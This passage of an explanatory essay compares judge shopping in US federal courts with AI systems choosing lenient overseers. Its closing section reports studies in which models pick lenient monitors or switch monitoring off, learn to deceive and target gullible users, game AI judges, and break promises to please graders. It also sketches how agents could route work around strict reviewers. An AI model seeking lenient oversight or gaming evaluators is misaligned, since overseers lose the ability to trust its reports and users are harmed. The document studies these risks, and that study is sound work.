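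The Northern District of Texas, home to Amarillo, declined within weeks. Its chief judge, David Godbey, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the district's judges had met and agreed not to change how they assigned cases. In 2023, Godbey had told Schumer that he recognised the public perception of judge shopping, but that the district's size would make a change difficult and he couldn't impose one alone.

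The main legal objection was that Congress had left case assignment to each court. Republican senators including McConnell made it in letters to chief judges. Others argued that choosing a judge is no worse than choosing a court, which the law often allows. Mead replies that choosing a court means picking a pool of judges, which is different from picking the one who will decide the case. He also points out that nobody had claimed Texas filed in small divisions for convenience.

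### Making it binding

To avoid relying on voluntary compliance, Shanor had proposed a national rule of procedure. It could require courts to choose a judge at random from across the district whenever a plaintiff seeks an order that would reach beyond it. The judiciary can adopt such rules, subject to approval by the Supreme Court and a chance for Congress to object. Local courts could still randomise more.

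An advisory committee took up the idea, but at its October 2024 meeting some judges doubted that a rule could override the statute on dividing up cases. The following month, Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024) reported that officials had privately signalled they would not go ahead. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, had threatened to vote against a bill to create more judgeships unless they dropped the idea.

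In January 2026, the agenda of the Committee on Rules of Practice & Procedure (2026) still included a report on random assignment and on how local courts were responding to the guidance. But *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2026) doesn't include the topic in its May overview of the committee's continuing work. Even if the committee hasn't formally dropped the idea of a binding rule, one doesn't look close.

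Congress could settle the question by changing the statute. Members have proposed at least six bills since 2023, with quite different remedies.

| Main sponsor | What the bill would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hirono, 2023 | Send all suits seeking nationwide orders to the federal court in Washington, DC | One court, which leans left, would hear them all |
| Sherrill, 2023 | Require plaintiffs to file such suits where at least two active judges hear cases | With two judges, a plaintiff could have even odds of getting its choice |
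| Wyden and Ross, 2023 | Cap the chance of drawing any one judge at 25%, and use three-judge panels for nationwide orders | Plaintiffs could still choose a favourable region |
| Schumer, 2024 | Require a random draw across the district for challenges to federal laws nationwide or state laws statewide | Plaintiffs could still choose a favourable district |
| McConnell, 2024 | Limit injunctions and change where companies can file for bankruptcy and patent owners can sue | Policy plaintiffs could still choose their judge |
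| Schmitt, 2026 | Require random assignment of all civil cases | Courts could still give a division's cases to one judge |

Wyden and Ross's 25% cap is the most precise of these. The U.S. Senate's *Fair Courts Act* would require each court to ensure that the probability of assigning a case to any particular judge "does not exceed 25 percent". An even draw would need at least four judges to meet the cap, so Fort Worth's three would not be enough, though the bill makes allowances for districts with few judges. The cap works best against a single unusual judge, because a plaintiff cares about the chance of getting any judge who will rule its way. If two of the four judges would do so, that chance is 50%, and if all four would, the cap makes no difference.

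Schmitt's BOASBERG Act sounds stricter, but Amarillo could apparently keep its arrangement, because one clause preserves courts' freedom to assign a division's cases to "1 or more judges". The bill would bar parties, lawyers and judges from influencing an assignment, and lawyers who tried to evade random assignment could have their cases thrown out. It would also bar courts from publishing who is on emergency duty, so that lawyers couldn't time an urgent request to reach a particular judge. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reports that court observers don't expect much to change.

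The bill seems to have a different target. Its name refers to James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington, DC, whom Schmitt calls a "rogue judge". According to *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026), the bill would prevent judges "from forcing their way onto cases". Both parties therefore support random assignment in principle, but each has aimed its bills mainly at judges whose rulings it dislikes.

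None of the six bills has become law. The 2023 and 2024 bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Fair Courts Act never got past its referral to a Senate committee, as Congress Docket's *Fair Courts Act of 2023* (2023) shows.

### Making a favourable judge worth less

The Supreme Court reduced the reward for judge shopping without changing how courts assign judges. Until 2025, a single trial judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may be no broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Finding a favourable judge is less useful to a group that wants to end a policy if that judge can protect only the people who sued.

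Plaintiffs still have other ways to get broad orders. In July 2025, less than two weeks after the decision, a judge in New Hampshire approved a class action and blocked enforcement of Trump's birthright citizenship order against affected children nationwide. The Court also did not decide whether a judge can cancel a federal regulation outright, as many of the Texas suits had asked. The decision may therefore have changed the form of these lawsuits more than the incentive to choose a judge. The abstract in *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports limited evidence from immigration cases that neither *CASA* nor the 2024 guidance has curbed the practice.

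The federal government has also begun judge shopping. KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) describes the Justice Department increasingly bringing cases to the Northern District of Texas, which still assigned cases by division in September 2026. In October, a Federal Trade Commission suit against a transgender health organisation in a Texas district renewed the debate over judge shopping, according to Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*. *CASA* does little to discourage such suits, because an order against a national organisation can have national effects even though it binds only the defendant. The guidance probably doesn't cover this kind of suit either, since the agency is enforcing a law against one organisation, not trying to block or require the law's enforcement everywhere.

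### A judge fixed in advance by law

Article 101 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that "no one may be removed from the jurisdiction of his lawful judge". The rule was meant to stop governments from sending cases to judges they could rely on, a practice the Nazi regime's special courts had made notorious.

Before the start of each year, a committee of judges at each German court adopts a plan that divides future cases by general criteria such as the subject, the first letter of a party's name or the order in which cases arrive. The committee can change the plan during the year only for reasons such as overload or a judge's long absence. In 1997, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that panels with more judges than a case needs must also decide in advance, in writing, which of their members will sit on which cases. A party who gets the wrong judge can appeal, and can complain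 to the Constitutional Court if the departure from the plan was arbitrary.

This prevents officials from picking a judge once they know what a case is about. It is less effective against plaintiffs, because anyone can inspect the plan, and a plaintiff who can choose among several courts can look up who would hear the case in each one. For years, German law let people suing over online publications file almost anywhere that readers could see the material, and many chose Hamburg, whose judges had a reputation for favouring people who sued the press. Random assignment prevents plaintiffs from predicting the judge, but outsiders may find it harder to tell whether someone tampered with the draw.

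A company that assigned its AI reviewers by a fixed written rule would have the same problem as the German courts. Managers couldn't quietly send an important change to a lenient reviewer, but an agent that learned the rule could shape its changes so that they went to one.

### Someone has to object

Most of these remedies start with a complaint from the other side. Defendants ask for a transfer and then for mandamus, and in the BellSouth case the plaintiffs objected to the company's choice of lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's proposal, as Shanor describes it, a court would draw a new judge only if a party objected to the first one within a reasonable time. The Alabama investigation was unusual because judges pursued it themselves.

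These safeguards can fail when both sides like the judge. In June 2025, the Justice Department sued Texas in Wichita Falls over a state law that gave some students without legal immigration status lower university fees. Within hours, Texas agreed that its law was invalid and Judge Reed O'Connor struck it down. Neither party had reason to question the choice of court or to appeal. The students who lost the lower fees weren't parties, and groups representing them could only ask to join the case afterwards.

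In AI review, usually no one complains when a lenient reviewer approves an agent's faulty change, because the agent has no reason to and the people the fault will harm don't know about it. A rule against seeking out a lenient overseer would also be hard to enforce if it depended on motive. The Alabama panel could question lawyers about what they intended, but an agent that has drifted toward a lenient reviewer may have done so without intending to.

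An appeal process would not help if only the agent could use it. Suppose the quick reviewer from the earlier example passes 40 of 100 faulty changes and rejects 60. The agent appeals the 60 rejections to the security reviewer, who passes 5% of faulty changes. If the two reviewers err independently, another 3 get through, for a total of 43. If someone else also appealed the 40 approvals, the security reviewer would let only 2 of them stand, and the total would fall to 5. In court, the opposing party has a reason to appeal rulings that favor the other side. A company that relies on AI reviewers would have to assign someone to appeal approvals.

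## Did random assignment stop judge shopping?

Random assignment stopped patent owners from choosing Judge Albright by filing in Waco, and new patent suits in the Western District of Texas fell by about 70%. But the July 25, 2022 order that introduced it covered only patent cases filed in Waco, and judge shopping continued elsewhere in Texas. By early 2025, the two busiest patent judges in the country were both in other Texas courthouses, where a plaintiff could be nearly certain of getting them.

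### Filings after the order

Ganglmair and colleagues measured the order's effect using US patent suits filed between July 2017 and October 2023. Patent suits might have declined everywhere in 2022, so they compared the change in the Western District's monthly filings with the change in other federal districts. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the order, the Western District's filings would have followed the trend elsewhere.

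In the year before the order, the district received an average of 76 new patent cases a month. The order reduced this by an estimated 54 cases, or 71%, to 22. Excluding IP Edge, a plaintiff whose burst of filings in June 2022 inflated the earlier figures, the estimated reduction was 48 cases. The researchers also compared the Western District's filings with a combined filing pattern from ten other popular patent courts, which had tracked the district's reasonably well before the order. This comparison implies a fall of about 68%.

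Albright's share of new patent cases filed in Waco fell from 100% to an average of 11% a month. An even draw would have given him slightly less, rising to 10% as departures reduced the pool to ten active judges. These figures leave out cases related to earlier ones, which the court often assigned without a draw.

Filings fell by less than Albright's share did, so some plaintiffs still chose the district. But most of the filings stopped as soon as plaintiffs could no longer pick him, which is strong evidence that he was why they had filed there.

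### Why a small chance was worth so little

The filing model described earlier helps explain the size of the drop. It weighs a lower risk of losing the patent before Albright (μ_L instead of μ_H) against a larger award elsewhere (W_H instead of W_L). As before, ω is the owner's chance of winning and N the income that depends on the patent. Now let ρ be the chance of drawing Albright, and k the cost of moving to another district, such as hiring new local lawyers. The owner files in the Western District if

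ρ · (1 − ω)(μ_H − μ_L) · N/2 ≥ ω(W_H − W_L) − k.

Before the order, ρ was 1. Reducing it to 1/10 removes 90% of the benefit on the left and leaves the right side unchanged.

The paper illustrates the model with ω = 1/2, μ_L = 1/8, μ_H = 1/4 and ρ = 1/10. It measures money relative to the Western District award. If that award is $1 million, N is $2 million, k is $50,000, and each party spends $250,000 on the case. If the owner could win $1.2 million in another district, the right side of the inequality is $50,000. When the owner was certain to get Albright, the left side was $62,500, so the owner filed in Waco. With a one-in-ten chance, the left side is $6,250, and the owner goes elsewhere. Even with the 25% chance that the Fair Courts Act would allow, the left side is only $15,625.

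Other owners would drop the suit. A defendant has no reason to settle if it knows the owner would lose money at trial. The owner's expected gain from a trial is ωW − (1 − ω)μN minus its costs, where W is the award and μ the average risk of invalidation. The table applies the same values to two patents, assuming the award is $1 million in both districts and ignoring the cost of moving.

| | Certain to get Albright | One-in-ten chance of Albright | Another district |
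|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of invalidation after a defeat | 12.5% | 23.75% | 25% |
| Expected gain if the patent is worth $2 million | $125,000 | $12,500 | $0 |
| Expected gain if the patent is worth $3 million | $62,500 | −$106,250 | −$125,000 |

The owner of the $3 million patent would have sued in Waco before the order, but now can't credibly threaten to sue anywhere. Random assignment deters the owner of the more valuable patent because that owner would lose more if the patent were invalidated. A higher risk of invalidation also discourages suing, so the model predicts that random assignment will mainly deter suits over valuable but weak patents.

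### Who stopped filing

Most of the patent owners who had sued in Waco stopped filing there, and the rest filed fewer cases. Firms that enforce patents without making products cut their filings by about 72%, close to the overall decline.

Ganglmair and colleagues couldn't observe a patent's value or weakness directly, so they used indirect signs. One was the size of a patent's family, the group of related patents that protect an invention in different countries. Owners are more likely to pay for wide protection if they expect to profit from it, so a larger family suggests a more valuable patent. Average family size fell from 7.5 among patents asserted before the order to 5.3 among those asserted afterwards. The later patents also cited more scientific papers and other non-patent sources, which suggests a more thorough search for earlier inventions. Their owners had asked the Patent Office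 for fewer repeat examinations, another sign of a stronger patent.

These differences fit the prediction, but several other measures of value and quality showed no significant change. Contrary to the model, the average patent-assertion firm still filing in Waco had 57 affiliates, up from 37. Large firms should have found it easier to leave because they have more experience in other courts. The paper suggests that risking one patent matters less to a firm that has many.

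Two of the three researchers, Helmers and Love, acknowledge funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are often defendants in patent suits and stand to gain from limits on judge shopping. But court filings are public, so others can check the main finding. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024) counted over 800 patent suits in the Western District in 2022 and slightly more than 400 in the year to August 2024. That is a smaller fall than in the study, partly because the study excludes related cases and uses the year before the order as its baseline.

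### What the draws revealed about Albright

Random assignment let Ganglmair and colleagues separate Albright's effect from the choices of the plaintiffs who had sought him out. They compared 34 cases that went to Albright with 164 that went to other judges.

The clearest difference was speed. After accounting for when each case began, Albright scheduled trials about 212 days earlier than the other judges, and hearings on the meaning of the patent's terms about 100 days earlier. But only 27 cases had a trial date, and these were planned dates that may have changed.

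The evidence on Albright's rulings is weaker. No defendant in his 34 cases asked him to pause the case for a Patent Office review, while three did before the other judges. None asked him to reject a patent for covering something unpatentable, while four did before the others. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant and interprets them as signs that defendants expected Albright to refuse. But with so few requests, even if the choice of judge made no difference, there would be a 57% chance that none of the three requests to pause fell among Albright's cases, and a 47% chance that none of the four other requests did.

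Defendants asked to transfer cases about as often before Albright as before his colleagues. Settlement rates were also similar, at 85% and 87%. Settlement terms are usually confidential, so defendants may still have paid more when they were assigned to Albright.

### The cost in speed and expertise

Under random assignment, a plaintiff who drew another judge could expect a trial about seven months later than with Albright. The delay hurts an inventor with a sound claim, but it also gives the defendant a better chance to have the Patent Office cancel a bad patent.

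Albright's experience with patent cases is harder to replace. He was due to leave the bench at the end of August 2026. In 2022 he received 688 new patent cases, by Bloomberg Law's count, while the other judges in his district handled fewer than 50 each. Roger Fulghum, a patent lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026), said few judges in the country had such mastery of patent law.

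Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as a move from a fast expert who may have been biased to slower judges who may be less biased but know less about patents. They don't measure whether the new judges decided patent questions less accurately. Assigning cases at random among several specialists would have kept more of the expertise, but no other judge in the district had a caseload close to Albright's.

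### Where the cases went

By October 2023, Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear sign that patent owners who had sued in Waco were moving their suits to other courts. They concluded that most had stopped suing. But they noted that if the earlier estimates of Albright's effect applied in reverse, about two-thirds of the missing cases should have gone elsewhere. Later figures make it more likely that cases moved to the Eastern District of Texas.

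| Patent suits filed | Western District of Texas | Eastern District of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 800 | Over 400 |
| Year to August 2024 | Slightly over 400 | Over 900 |
| 2025 | 531 | 1,245 |

The first two rows are Bloomberg Law's counts, and the third comes from The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). Together, the two districts received roughly 1,200 suits in 2022 and 1,300 in the year to August 2024, so the Eastern District's gain more than made up for the Western District's loss. In 2025, they received 39% of the 4,547 patent suits filed nationwide.

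The study may have missed this shift because it covered only owners and patents that had already appeared in Waco. It would not count someone who acquired a patent in 2024 and sued in the Eastern District, even if that person would once have sued in Waco. Its data also ended before most of the growth in the Eastern District. Finnegan (2026), a law firm, reports that the district's 2025 total was nearly double its 2023 total.

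A predictable judge again attracted plaintiffs. In January 2023, Rodney Gilstrap, then the Eastern District's chief judge, signed an order giving himself 90% of civil cases filed in Marshall. A plaintiff there was far more likely to get Gilstrap than a plaintiff in Waco was to get Albright. Ricardo Bonilla, a lawyer who defends companies in patent suits, told Bloomberg Law that plaintiffs wanted consistency rather than the Western District's "roulette wheel". In 2022, almost all the suits against his clients were in the Western District, but by 2024 many were in the Eastern.

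The Eastern District's growth had other causes besides the Waco order. Farella Braun + Martel's *EDTX's Resurgence as the Top Patent Hot Spot* also points to Delaware, one of the district's main competitors, where some patent owners left after the chief judge began requiring parties to disclose who was funding their lawsuits. Patent suits also rose by almost a fifth nationwide in 2025, so some of the growth was probably new litigation.

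The concentration continued in 2026. In its *Patent Dispute Report*, Unified Patents (2026), an organisation that challenges patents, counted 650 suits by patent-assertion firms in the third quarter. The Eastern District received 53.7% of them, up from 44.2% in 2025.

### Another judge in the same district

Patent owners also found a new judge inside the Western District. David Counts is the only district judge in its Midland-Odessa Division, which the Waco order didn't cover. He had seen almost no patent cases before the order. One week after it took effect, he adopted procedures for patent cases based largely on Albright's, according to *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook* (2025) by RPX, a company that helps businesses defend against patent suits.

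Counts's patent caseload doubled in 2024, and patent-assertion firms brought 95% of it. By the first quarter of 2025, he had 6% of the country's patent cases, second only to Gilstrap, while Albright had 2%.

This resembles forum selling, but there is an innocent explanation for the timing. Counts was one of the twelve judges in the Waco draw, so he was about to receive patent cases and needed rules for handling them, and the lawyers involved already knew Albright's. It was also still unclear in early 2025 whether Counts favoured patent owners. RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright’s Caseload in 2024* (2025) notes that he had not yet granted a contested request to transfer a case or pause it for a Patent Office review, but says his approach was still uncertain. Plaintiffs may have valued the certainty of getting one judge with known procedures.

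The district has left this option open. The Western District of Texas's *Amended Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2026), in force since August, keeps the random draw for Waco's patent cases but gives Judge Counts every case filed in Midland-Odessa. If a company introduced a random draw for its strictest category of code changes but left a lenient reviewer in charge of another category, its agents could similarly avoid the draw by submitting changes under that other category.

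### Cases that skip the draw

Even in Waco, many cases never entered the draw. If a plaintiff had already sued over the same patent before Albright, the court usually assigned him the new case too. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* (2023) found that he was receiving about half of all patent cases filed in Waco, more than five times as many as any other judge in the pool. This is consistent with his 11% share in the study, which counted only cases with no such earlier suit.

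The exemption favoured plaintiffs who had reached Albright while they could still choose him. Its effect should fade as those older cases end. The Western District of Texas' *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024) also tightened the rule in May 2024. It requires a party that wants to combine patent cases to give legal and factual reasons to the judge who would lose the case. Albright still received 123 patent cases in the year to August 2024, about 30% of the district's total, though the stricter rule covered only the last two months of that period.

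Judges can also move a case after the draw. The Western District's 2026 rules let any judge reassign any case to another judge if both agree. This may help when a judge is ill or overloaded, but it means the judge who decides a case isn't necessarily the one chosen at random.

### Was the draw itself random?

Researchers usually test whether assignment was random by checking whether each judge received similar cases. Ganglmair and colleagues compared Albright's cases with those of the other judges on 21 characteristics of the parties and patents. They found only one marginally significant difference, in the size of the defendants, which is about what chance would produce.

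It is more puzzling that Albright had 34 of the 198 cases in the comparison, or 17%, since an even draw among ten judges would give him about 20. An even draw would give him 34 or more well under 1% of the time. Some related cases may have ended up in the sample despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them, or the draw may not have been even. The 11% average gives each month equal weight, so it can differ from his share of the total.

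In other courts, random assignment is limited in less obvious ways. *Constitutional Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2024) reviewed hundreds of local rules and orders and found that courts often assign cases non-randomly. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that litigants have no constitutional right to random assignment. Semi-retired judges can often choose which kinds of cases they take and how many, so the real pool may be smaller than the full list of judges.

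In 2023, the prosecution of Donald Trump over classified documents went to Judge Aileen Cannon in southern Florida. Cannon had earlier ruled for Trump in a civil case about the same documents, and an appeals court had reversed her. The court's clerk said that other judges had probably reached their yearly quotas, which made Cannon's selection more likely. Even an honest draw could therefore have had few possible results.

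Federal appeals courts don't always assign judges at random either. They usually decide cases in panels of three judges, and Macfarlane cites a 2015 article by Chilton and Levy that challenges most scholars' assumption that courts form these panels at random. She also describes a practice in which a trial judge sits temporarily on an appeals court to hear a particular case, with colleagues the court has chosen to make the experience educational. The purpose may be harmless, but a litigant who expects an appeal to correct a biased trial judge can't assume that the court chose the whole panel at random.

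### Beating a draw from outside

A random draw can also become predictable when a court tries to share work fairly. If four judges must each receive one case before any receives a second, anyone who sees the first three assignments knows who will get the fourth. A party that can wait a day or two before filing can use this to pick its judge.

There is evidence that sophisticated parties may do something similar in bankruptcy. Many courts give a busy judge a lower chance of receiving the next case. The Kelley School of Business describes research by Kleiner and Hüther on hedge funds with a stake in bankrupt companies. Funds that hold secured debt, which is backed by particular assets, generally prefer liquidation. Those that hold unsecured debt or shares usually recover more if the company survives, and Kleiner and Hüther found that they were less likely to face a judge who tends to turn reorganisations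 into liquidations.

They argue that informed investors can predict assignments from judges' workloads and can influence when a company files. The pattern is indirect evidence of this, since it doesn't show an investor timing any particular filing. Kleiner also says the results don't mean that judges are never assigned at random.

Earlier checks had found little wrong. Researchers who contacted every US bankruptcy court found only one that reported assigning judges non-randomly (Oxford Faculty of Law, 2022). Other studies found that a company's characteristics didn't predict its judge. Both findings are compatible with manipulation by a few well-informed parties. They could exploit a procedure that the court follows honestly, and an average across all companies could hide them. A company that always sent work to its least busy AI reviewer would face the same problem if its agents could see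 the queue.

Manipulation may also affect overseers other than judges. In the simplest form of consumer bankruptcy, a trustee, usually a private lawyer, audits the debtor's finances and looks for assets to sell. Courts are supposed to assign these trustees at random. *Manipulating Random Assignment* examined three large jurisdictions, covering Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York, and concluded that random assignment was failing in two of them.

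## Do AI systems exploit evaluators who are easy to please?

In the most direct test so far, AI models that could choose who monitored them mostly picked the monitors whose names suggested the least scrutiny. But the monitors never gave a verdict, so the models had nothing to gain from leniency. In most other experiments, researchers assign the model an evaluator and study how the model adapts. Those experiments show that training can teach a model to exploit people who are easy to please, and that models differ widely in how readily they take advantage of someone.

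### Choosing between monitors

In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 on 150 tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. Some were maths or science questions that came with a hint or a supposedly leaked answer. Others were requests for advice that included personal details, such as the user's age, that might bias the reply.

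A model could report its own misbehaviour by calling a software tool. Each tool sent the report to a different monitor, and the tools differed only in the monitor's name. The model could also call tools that switched a monitor off for the rest of the task. Afterwards, GPT-5 read the whole session and decided whether the model had misbehaved, and how badly.

When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 flagged. That was too few to compare monitors, so the evidence on choice comes from two other conditions. The instructions required at least one tool call in one condition and made the model's evaluation depend on making a call in the other.

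When models chose between one AI monitor and one human monitor, most strongly favoured the AI. Golchin and Wetter then offered an AI monitor and three human ones, called junior, senior and lead. The AI and the junior human received most of the reports, the senior human received far fewer, and the lead received almost none. The DeepSeek models still preferred the AI, but gpt-oss-120b moved most of its reports to the junior human, as did Kimi K2.6 for two of the three kinds of misbehaviour.

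The models usually said they chose an AI monitor because it was efficient and wouldn't burden a person. Golchin and Wetter call these explanations confabulated, because the tool descriptions don't mention efficiency. That inference seems hasty, since a model can know from its training data that people's time is scarce. The switch by gpt-oss-120b from the AI to a junior human is better evidence against the explanations, because efficiency can't explain choosing a person who is no faster than the AI.

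Ordinary office practice might explain why the models chose the junior monitor, though. Minor matters usually go to junior staff, and the models described almost everything they reported as minor. Of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high in severity, the models labelled 474 as low. The junior monitor was a sensible choice if the models believed their own labels, but they were seeking leniency if they understated the severity to justify an easier monitor. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the labels hardly varied.

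The experiment also did not measure how strict the models thought the AI monitor was. Golchin and Wetter infer that it seemed lenient from how often the models chose it. A better test would show the models each monitor's past decisions and let new decisions affect the models' reward. Real AI judges differ enough for this to matter, and this kind of variance drives drift toward lenient judges. When eleven models graded the same conversations in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), their average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72.

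In another condition, the researchers blocked the first two calls to whichever tool a model tried first. *Do AI models want to be monitored*, Golchin and Wetter's own summary, reports that models almost never kept trying until the tool worked, and most switched to another monitor. With four monitors available, the most common switch was from the AI to the junior human, in 38% of runs.

Some models switched monitoring off instead. With two monitors available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. This may be less alarming than it looks, because any tool call satisfied the instructions, including one that switched a monitor off. A model that believed it had done nothing wrong could comply this way without filing a false report.

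Training may strengthen a preference for lenient evaluators. Golchin and Wetter cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to exploit flawed grading prefer lenient graders. The four models in the newer test showed a similar preference, though the researchers had not trained them to exploit grading.

### Learning which users to exploit

Much of the concern about models exploiting easily pleased people goes back to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies, as a person might with a thumbs up or down. In each of four settings, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and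 repeated the process.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky act | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
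| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In these runs, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. Since most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, the researchers also trained models on mixed groups of users in the therapy setting. Only some of these users, called "gameable," rewarded harmful encouragement. Background at the start of each conversation described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

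Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved harmfully only toward them. It also learned to target these users from other differences in their backgrounds, without the word "gullible" or anything like it.

A simple calculation, not from the paper, shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve only harmful advice, while the rest approve only good advice. A model that always gives good advice gets approval 98% of the time, and one that always gives harmful advice gets it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the users apart can give each the advice they approve and get approval every time. Training therefore rewards targeting gameable users, however few there are, as long as the model can identify them.

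The harm is also hard to notice. In this example, targeting raises average approval by only 2 percentage points, and a random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no gameable user. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

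The first of the two main remedies tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were.

For the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini reviewed conversations before training and vetoed the harmful ones. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a finer scale of harm and one that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. A second overseer can push a model toward behavior which that overseer tends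 to miss.

Something similar can happen when the only evaluator is an AI judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing. When the researchers regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

Williams and colleagues also let their models reason in private before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded that reasoning. If an overseer asked such a model why it treated one user differently, the answer might therefore sound sincere but be useless.

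Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated users' feedback was unrealistic in some settings. The models also could not choose their users, so when 2% of users were gameable, only about 2% of conversations offered a chance to exploit someone. But if one code reviewer in fifty were easy to fool, a coding agent that could choose its reviewer could send that person all its work.

### Customers who reveal a weakness

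Models can also take advantage of people without being trained to do so in the experiment. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. In one scenario, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The researchers first recorded which option the model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other one in an instruction the customer could not see.

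Each customer also mentioned one personal circumstance. A vulnerable customer might say that money was extremely tight, while an otherwise identical customer said that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a reply used this circumstance to push the company's option. Let V be that share for vulnerable customers and C the share for the matched customers, with the subscript 1 when the model had a hidden goal and 0 when it had none. The targeting effect is then

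τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

A positive τ means the hidden goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for matched customers. Subtracting the matched customers' figures removes any general increase in pushy sales talk.

Across the nine open models, τ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for those in distress. The models exploited self-described novices slightly less than customers who said they were well informed, and it made no difference whether a customer had anyone to ask. In all, 12 of the 15 models used distress or financial strain to promote the hidden goal.

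The models differed much more in whether they pursued the goal at all. The following figures are from the condition in which models were given the goal but not told to conceal it.

| Model | Replies that pushed the company's option |
|---|---|
| Gemini models | 86.5% to 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.9% |
| Nine open models, average | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2.1% or less |

GPT-6.1-sol stayed at or below 2.1% under every version of the instructions. When GPT-5.4-mini pushed the company's option, it was less likely to exploit a customer's money worries than the same customer's claim to be financially comfortable. In one reply, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell. The newest Gemini model did the opposite, with a τ of 21.6 points for money worries. Newer models are therefore not consistently more or less exploitative,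 and the GPT results suggest that developers can prevent much of this behaviour.

Promising the open models 100 points for success seemed to make them push the company's option more often, in 69.3% of replies, up from 54.1%. The instructions that promised the points also told the models to consider what the customer wanted and feared, so the points may not have caused the whole increase.

Jiang and colleagues studied models' single replies to invented customers who each had two options, and did not test whether real people would follow the advice. A more important limitation for oversight is that the customers did not evaluate the models or give feedback, and the models were following an employer's instructions. GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to promote a worse option is encouraging, but it doesn't show which code reviewer the model would choose.

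General-purpose AI judges were also poor at spotting the exploitation. They averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone. A company that relied on a general-purpose judge to catch exploitation would miss a lot of it.

### Doing what the grader wants

A model that exploits one type of user may have learned only that certain cues go with certain replies. It would be closer to the strategic agent described earlier if it formed a belief about what its evaluator rewards and acted on that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model does this.

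Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. Since the copies differed only in the documents they had seen, a difference in behaviour showed how much the grader's preferences influenced the model compared with the leadership's.

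They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capability, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded completion. It may therefore have already assumed that graders cared more about finished tasks than about honesty. Learning otherwise made it far more honest.

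Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests produced a similar change. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 afterwards.

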